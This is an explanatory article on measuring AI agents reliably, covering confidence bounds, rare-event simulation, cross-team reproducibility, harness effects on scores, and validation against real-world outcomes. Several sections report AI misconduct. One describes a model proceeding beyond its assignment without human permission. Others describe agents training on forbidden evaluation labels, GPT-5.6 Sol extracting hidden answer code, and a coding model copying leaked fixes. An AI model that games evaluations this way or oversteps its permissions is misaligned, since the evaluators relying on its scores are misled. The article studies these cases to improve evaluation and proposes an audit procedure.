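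Princeton University recommends minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before deployment, with stricter ones where no person checks the work. A coding assistant whose user reviews every change may be useful with moderate reliability, but an agent that issues refunds by itself may not be acceptable even if it is 90 percent reliable. Verifying that a system meets a consistency threshold takes many attempts. After ten successes in ten attempts, the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound on the success rate is 74 percent. At that rate, the chance of five successes in a row would be only 22 percent.

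### Rare-event simulation

Ordinary simulations rarely produce a dam failure or a network outage, so engineers can't rely on them to estimate the probability of one. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, estimating it with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about a million ordinary runs. Rare-event simulation makes the event happen more often in the simulation, then corrects the estimate to account for the change.

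One method, importance sampling, draws the random inputs from an altered distribution, for example one with more storms. If $f(x)$ is the probability of a run's random inputs under normal conditions and $g(x)$ their probability under the altered ones, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if the event occurred in run $i$ and 0 otherwise. A failure in a run that was ten times as likely under the altered conditions counts as a tenth of a failure.

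Another method, splitting, divides the path to the event into stages. The modeller saves each run that reaches the next stage and starts several new runs from there, then multiplies the stages' probabilities to estimate the probability of the event. If an event requires passing three stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance, its probability is 1 in 1,000. Under ideal conditions, 1,000 trials of each stage estimate that probability with a relative error of about 16 percent, compared with 58 percent for 3,000 complete runs.

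An evaluator can make failures more common by giving an agent harder tasks or ambiguous instructions. The main obstacle is converting the resulting failure rate into a rate for ordinary use. A modeller knows $f$ and $g$ because they are part of the simulation, but an evaluator rarely knows how often real users create such situations. If the alteration changes the model's text, the correction also requires the probability of every token, which providers of hosted models usually don't supply in full. Over a long attempt, the product of the token-probability ratios would vary so much that a few runs could largely determine the estimate.

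Splitting avoids that calculation, but the evaluator must be able to restore the agent and its whole environment to the saved point, and must know which situations lead towards the failure. The steps of The Last Ones mark progress towards completing the range, but an unsanctioned action may have no such stages before it.

Socket relays results from AISI that illustrate the difficulty. AISI selected attempts that were more likely to lead GPT-6 Astra outside its assignment. In these attempts, the model tried to ask permission 81 percent of the time, but 27 percent of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. If 2 percent of ordinary attempts reached such a situation, and the same 27 percent rate applied, the model would go ahead this way in about 0.5 percent of all ordinary attempts. If 20 percent did, the figure would be about 5 percent. An evaluator would need to observe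 a large sample of ordinary use to choose between these figures.

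## Testing whether the result holds outside the original setup

Repeating an evaluation narrows the interval around whatever the setup measures, including its bias. Let $T$ be the quantity that the claim is about, $b$ the setup's bias, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of one run and $\bar x$ the mean of $n$ runs. The mean squared error is then

$$\mathrm{E}\big[(\bar x-T)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

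More runs reduce random error but not bias in the setup. Suppose the agent in the running example really solves 50 percent of the tasks, but a faulty grader lowers its expected score to 47 percent. After one run, the 95 percent interval contains the true 50 percent about 43 percent of the time. After ten runs, it almost never does. Finding the bias requires changing the setup or comparing its results with something outside it.

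### Repeatability and reproducibility

In measurement laboratories, repeatability is how closely results agree when the same team measures the same thing again with the same equipment, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when other teams measure it with their own equipment. If one evaluator runs an AI evaluation ten times, the results show only its repeatability.

An interlaboratory study estimates both. For an AI evaluation, the organiser gives $p$ teams the same model version, the same tasks and the same written definition of success. Each team builds its own harness, sets up its own containers and makes $n$ runs. Let $s_j$ be the standard deviation of team $j$'s runs and $s_{\bar x}^2$ the variance of the teams' mean scores. Then

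$$s_r^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} s_j^2, \qquad s_L^2 = s_{\bar x}^2-\frac{s_r^2}{n}, \qquad s_R^2 = s_r^2+s_L^2$$

Here $s_r$ is the repeatability standard deviation, $s_L$ the standard deviation between teams and $s_R$ the reproducibility standard deviation.

Suppose six teams make five runs each. Their mean scores are 50, 47, 52, 49, 54 and 48 percent, and runs by the same team have a standard deviation of 1.41 points. The means have a variance of 6.8, of which 0.4 comes from run-to-run variation, so $s_L$ is 2.5 points and $s_R$ is 2.9. Two single runs by the same team should differ by less than 3.9 points 95 percent of the time, and two single runs by different teams by less than 8.0. Six teams give only a rough estimate of $s_L$, but more runs by each team would hardly improve it. If these variances are right, 30 runs estimate the score that a typical team would get with these standard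 errors:

| Teams | Runs per team | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.54 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.06 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.70 |

The teams also have to be independent. If all of them download the same harness, the study can't reveal a fault in it.

Simulation modellers use a similar check when they write a second program from a published model's description. *Model-independent comparison of simulation output* (Fachada, Lopes and colleagues, 2015) describes three standards of agreement, taken from earlier work by Axtell and colleagues. Numerical identity means both programs give exactly the same output. Distributional equivalence means their outputs have the same statistical distribution. Relational alignment means only that their outputs respond similarly to changes in the inputs. Modellers usually aim for distributional equivalence when both programs are random.

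An evaluation can be perfectly repeatable when the evaluator controls the whole system. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports rerunning 800 calls to each of two locally run models on a fresh server, and every output matched the original token for token.

Writing a second implementation of a program can expose mistakes that rerunning the first would not reveal. Fachada and colleagues report that Edmonds and Hales reimplemented a published model of cooperation twice, found several shortcomings in the original, and concluded that nobody should trust a simulation until someone has replicated it.

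The second team should also redo the analysis. When Sarkar audited his own ranking of models, he found that four further results depended on analysis choices he had not documented. One choice was how long a slow model could take before he classed it as unavailable. Such choices can change the main result even when every model output stays the same.

Different teams often get similar scores on simple tests. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its independent runs and found that most matched closely. Agent evaluations have more parts that can differ between teams.

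### Harnesses and providers

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* examines these parts one by one. Four popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond, the 198-question version of the test, use different prompts and default temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied these settings for one of OpenAI's open-weight models, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. With so few questions, this difference was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw similar variation without changing the settings. News reports that attribute the six-point difference to the prompt therefore overstate the result.

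Changing the harness had a much larger effect, moving GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These gaps are about 7 and 10 times the median run-to-run standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on the same benchmark.

With open-weight models, the company that hosts the model can matter even more. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80 percent on GPQA-Diamond with the best of 15 providers and below 40 percent with the worst. Epoch AI had averaged four runs for each provider, so luck does not explain the gap. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers or cut answers off below the advertised length. OpenRouter, the service that forwarded the requests, did not pass the requested reasoning effort to one provider.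 To show what evaluators face, Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this test, but it normally removes such errors before publishing a score.

How a program communicates with the model can also change the score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an even larger gap between harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the system needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses:

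| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

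OpenAI had already studied this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

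Many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent on the unpublished games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and that TNW had printed the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol, but 37 points of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

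### When a gap is an error

A gap between the scores from two setups is an error if one setup doesn't work as described. For example, a provider might advertise long answers but cut them short. The evaluator should then fix the problem or switch providers, and rerun the test. If both setups work as described, the scores measure different things, and averaging them wouldn't give a useful measure of either.

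The two ARC-AGI-3 scores are of this second kind. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under one minimal interface, and the adapter to show what a model can do with its provider's tools. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings of its products, because it trains its models to work with them. This argument holds for people who will use those products, though OpenAI also benefits from the higher score. Epoch AI warns that adapting the harness to each model makes comparisons harder and encourages developers to tune the harness to the test. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, labeled separately.

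A single setting can cause both kinds of gap. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's tests, raising the memory and processor allowance to about three times the specification mainly prevented spurious failures, while larger allowances also helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before. So the first increase mainly removed an error, and going further changed what the test measured. For version 4.0 of its benchmark, Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores.

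Whether an error in a benchmark matters depends on what the scores are used to claim. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The old scores were still good evidence of which agents were better, though they didn't reliably show how much of this work the agents could do.

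Published scores often come from setups that changed between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, examines the SWE-bench Verified scores that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 and concludes that only the Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scores are comparable with each other. Averaging ten trials instead of five doesn't harm a comparison, because it makes a score more precise without changing its expected value, but new tools or a new prompt can change the expected value.

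Providers can also change a hosted model between two tests. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) retests original and revised harnesses on 20 ARC-AGI-3 games, three times each. To account for possible changes by the provider, it compares new runs of the revised harness only with new runs of the original. The original and the revision ran at the same time in all three pairs.

### Rule-breaking among the highest scores

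An agent can also get a high score by doing something the task forbids. In the flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 10 of the 312 second-stage runs broke the data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five runs trained their program on a labelled file reserved for evaluation. The other five calculated statistics from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. Without these ten runs, the best AUC fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

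Removing the seven rule-breaking runs hardly changed the averages. The spread between the six pairings' means was 0.0098 with those runs and 0.0095 without them. But the runs are a serious problem for a team that keeps only its best attempt. If it drew ten of the 312 runs at random and kept the highest score, it would choose a rule-breaking run about 20 percent of the time.

The hidden test set did not expose the violations, because no agent had read it. The five programs trained on the forbidden file scored well, and may really have predicted better, because the file gave them more data from the same year as the test than the rules allowed.

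METR (2026) had a harder problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

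| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes overstates it if the model cheated because it could not solve them. Leaving them out assumes that the model's honest attempts show how it would have done on the tasks where it cheated. It also left METR with no data for several long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

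Running the same tasks again would not settle the matter, because the model would probably cheat again. METR would have to fix the tasks or clarify the rules, then run new attempts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a study of 13 agents by Chen and colleagues, in which explicitly telling the agents not to use the public labels mostly stopped them from exploiting those labels. But a score from an agent given this instruction does not show how the agent behaves without it.

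### An audit that does not depend on the score

Evaluators tend to check only results that look too good. This penalises strong agents and misses violations that didn't raise the score. One of the rule-breaking runs in the flight study scored 0.7116, lower than the score of the program it started from. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also tried flagging runs whose evaluation scores were much higher than their scores on the hidden test. That screen would have excluded two compliant runs and missed two that had trained on the forbidden labels.

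They relied instead on two automatic traces, which they applied to every program the agents delivered. One followed the forbidden labels through the code, and the other looked for statistics taken from the batch being scored. They then read every hit and cleared seven. A general procedure based on this approach has five steps:

1. Before the runs, write down which files, tools and methods are off limits, and how violations will count.
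2. Make violations impossible where that is practical, for example by keeping the labels on a separate server that returns only a score.
3. Run the same automatic checks on every attempt, including failures.
4. Give all the hits, and a random sample of the attempts without hits, to reviewers who can't see the score or the agent's name.
5. Publish each verdict with its reason, the share of violations for each agent, and the score under each reasonable way of counting them.

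The random sample in step 4 matters because an automatic check can find only the violations its designer thought of. If reviewers find no violations in 59 randomly chosen attempts that the check did not flag, then probably fewer than 5 percent of all unflagged attempts contain one, provided the reviewers can recognise a violation.

Some checks don't require reading code. If a program's prediction for one flight changes when the other flights in the batch change, the program is using the batch. The Decoder reports that a coding model called IQuest-Coder got high scores on SWE-bench because the container included the project's later history, from which the model copied the fixes. A simple check of the environment could have caught this leak.

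### Comparing results with the real world

An evaluation can follow its own rules and still predict real performance badly. Simulation modellers check for a similar problem through operational validation, which tests whether a model's output is accurate enough for its purpose. They decide how much error is acceptable, then compare the output with observations not used to tune the model. According to Fachada and colleagues, modellers usually prefer confidence intervals to significance tests for this comparison, because a model is only an approximation and some difference is almost certain.

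Suppose a company wants its evaluation to predict, to within 10 percentage points, how often maintainers will accept an agent's bug fixes. The agent scores 50 percent, with a standard error of 1.79 points for similar tasks. The maintainers then accept 84 of its next 200 fixes, or 42 percent. The 90 percent interval for the gap between the score and the acceptance rate runs from about 2 to 14 points, so the company has not yet shown that the evaluation is accurate enough. It needs more maintainer decisions, because further runs of the evaluation would hardly narrow this interval.

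Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues made such a comparison with repeated runs in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025). They used agents based on a language model to simulate the technology section of Voat, a discussion site similar to Reddit. They set the number of users and the posting rate from ten 30-day periods of real data. They then ran the simulation 30 times with different seeds and compared the results with 30 other real periods. The table gives means with 99 percent intervals.

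| Measure | Simulation | Real forum | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threads | 593 (577–610) | 569 (495–642) | Yes |
| Comments | 904 (880–927) | 733 (601–865) | No |
| Different users | 610 (595–625) | 591 (505–677) | Yes |
| Users active per day | 37.3 (36.6–38.0) | 32.7 (27.7–37.6) | Yes |
| Mean toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.143 (0.135–0.151) | 0.119 (0.108–0.129) | No |

Two averages can be far apart even when their intervals overlap. For daily active users, the published figures imply a 99 percent interval of −0.4 to 9.6 for the difference, so the simulation could be almost 30 percent too high. The difference is significant at the 95 percent level. With a tolerance of 10 percent of the real average, neither daily users nor new threads would pass an equivalence test. Tomašević and colleagues describe the matches as coarse agreement.

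The matches are also in quantities close to those the researchers had tuned, such as the number of users. The simulation did worse on the structure of the discussions, which is a harder test. The small core of users that dominates the real forum contains about 5 percent of the people in its main network, but the simulated core contained 20 percent. Pairs of simulated users were also less likely to interact repeatedly, which Tomašević and colleagues attribute partly to the agents' lack of memory.

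Comparing average toxicity hides errors in opposite directions. Simulated opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were about 15 percent less toxic than real comments. Lowering all toxicity until the averages matched would make the simulated comments less realistic.

### Gains that shrank on later data

The hidden test in the flight-delay study was more demanding than most, with a million flights that no agent had seen. But these flights came from 2006, the same year as the data the agents used to tune their programs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka later retrained all 464 scored programs from the second and third stages and tested them on a million flights from 2007.

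| Result | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Compliant runs worse than the starting program | 0 of 446 | 33 of 446 |
| Gain from keeping the best of three attempts | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |

Only a third of the average gain remained. The starting program did slightly better on the 2007 flights than on the 2006 flights, so the later year was not simply harder to predict. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not test why the gains shrank.

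About 150 runs of each model gave a precise estimate of the larger model's advantage for 2006, with a 95 percent interval of 0.0066 to 0.0115. The 2007 advantage is far below that interval, which accounted for chance differences between runs but not for the change of year. The larger model was still better in 2007, by 3.8 standard errors, but the evidence that it helps pi more than OpenCode weakened from 3.3 standard errors to 1.3. These results cover only one later year, and the advantage might shrink by more or less in another.

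### The signal-to-noise paradox

The spread between a model's runs can also be misleading. In the forum simulation, the number of new threads had a standard deviation of 32 between runs, but the real number had a standard deviation of 146 between periods. Someone who forecast a month's threads as the simulation's average plus or minus two of its standard deviations would expect to be right 95 percent of the time. If the real numbers are roughly normally distributed, the forecast would be right only about a third of the time.

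Some climate models have the opposite fault and make the world look less predictable than it is. *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) says that Scaife and Smith reviewed many cases where the average of a model's runs predicted the real weather better than it predicted another run of the same model. Climate scientists call this the signal-to-noise paradox, because one would expect the average to predict another run at least as well.

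A simple statistical model shows how it can arise. *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* (2015) assumes that forecasts and reality share a predictable signal. For year $t$ and model run $r$, it can be written as

$$y_t = \mu_y + s_t + \epsilon_t, \qquad x_{t,r} = \mu_x + \beta s_t + \eta_{t,r}$$

Here $y_t$ is the observation, $x_{t,r}$ the model's result and $s_t$ the signal. The terms $\epsilon_t$ and $\eta_{t,r}$ are unpredictable noise, $\mu_y$ and $\mu_x$ are averages, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the model responds to the signal. Averaging many runs removes $\eta$ and leaves $\beta s_t$. The ratio of predictable components compares how well this average correlates with reality and with a single run:

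$$\mathrm{RPC} = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\bar x,\,y)}{\mathrm{corr}(\bar x,\,x_r)}$$

Suppose the signal causes 36 percent of the real variance, so the average of the model's runs correlates with reality at 0.6. If the model responds only half as strongly to the signal but has the same total variance, the signal causes 9 percent of the variance between runs, and the average correlates with a single run at 0.3. The ratio of the two correlations is then 2. A forecaster who looked only at the runs would conclude that 9 percent of the real variance is predictable, when the true figure is 36 percent. More runs would only make the 9 percent estimate more precise.

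Only observations can reveal the mistake, and they are scarce. With 20 winters of data, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.21 to 0.82, so the ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.7. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) criticises an earlier claim of the paradox that rested on few runs and gave no uncertainty estimate. Researchers are still improving the estimate of the ratio, as in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* (2026), and some dispute that the result is paradoxical.

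An AI evaluation could also overstate the role of luck. If simulated customers answer erratically, an agent's success will look mostly like luck, even though the type of request might largely determine whether it succeeds with real customers. The evaluator could find this out only by recording how the agent performs with real customers.

### When there are no real outcomes to compare with

Evaluators of frontier models may have no such record, especially for rare and dangerous outcomes. They cannot wait for a serious cyberattack to find out whether a test predicted it, and developers may replace a model before enough evidence from its use has accumulated. This is much less of a problem for everyday work such as programming or customer service, where companies can record accepted fixes, reversed refunds and complaints within weeks.

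When real outcomes are missing, one partial substitute is to have another team build the evaluation independently from its written description. Fachada and colleagues recommend this for simulations when real data are hard or impossible to get. It can expose programming errors and hidden assumptions, but both teams will be wrong if the description leaves out something important, such as human defenders who would respond to an attack.

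Evaluators can also look at other evidence about the same model. When METR's own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems in software and research work. This is reasonable, but the scores came from OpenAI, and reasoning from a trend works worst when a model departs from it, which is the case a safety evaluator most needs to notice.

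Another substitute is to use tasks written after the developer has finished training the model and tuning the harness. These can show whether a score depended on familiar material, as the 2007 flights did for the tuned programs. Evaluators can also run a new test on older models whose performance in real use they already know. If the test ranks those models in the wrong order, it is probably a poor guide to new ones. A correct ranking supports the test only moderately, because a newer model may succeed or fail in ways the older ones never did.
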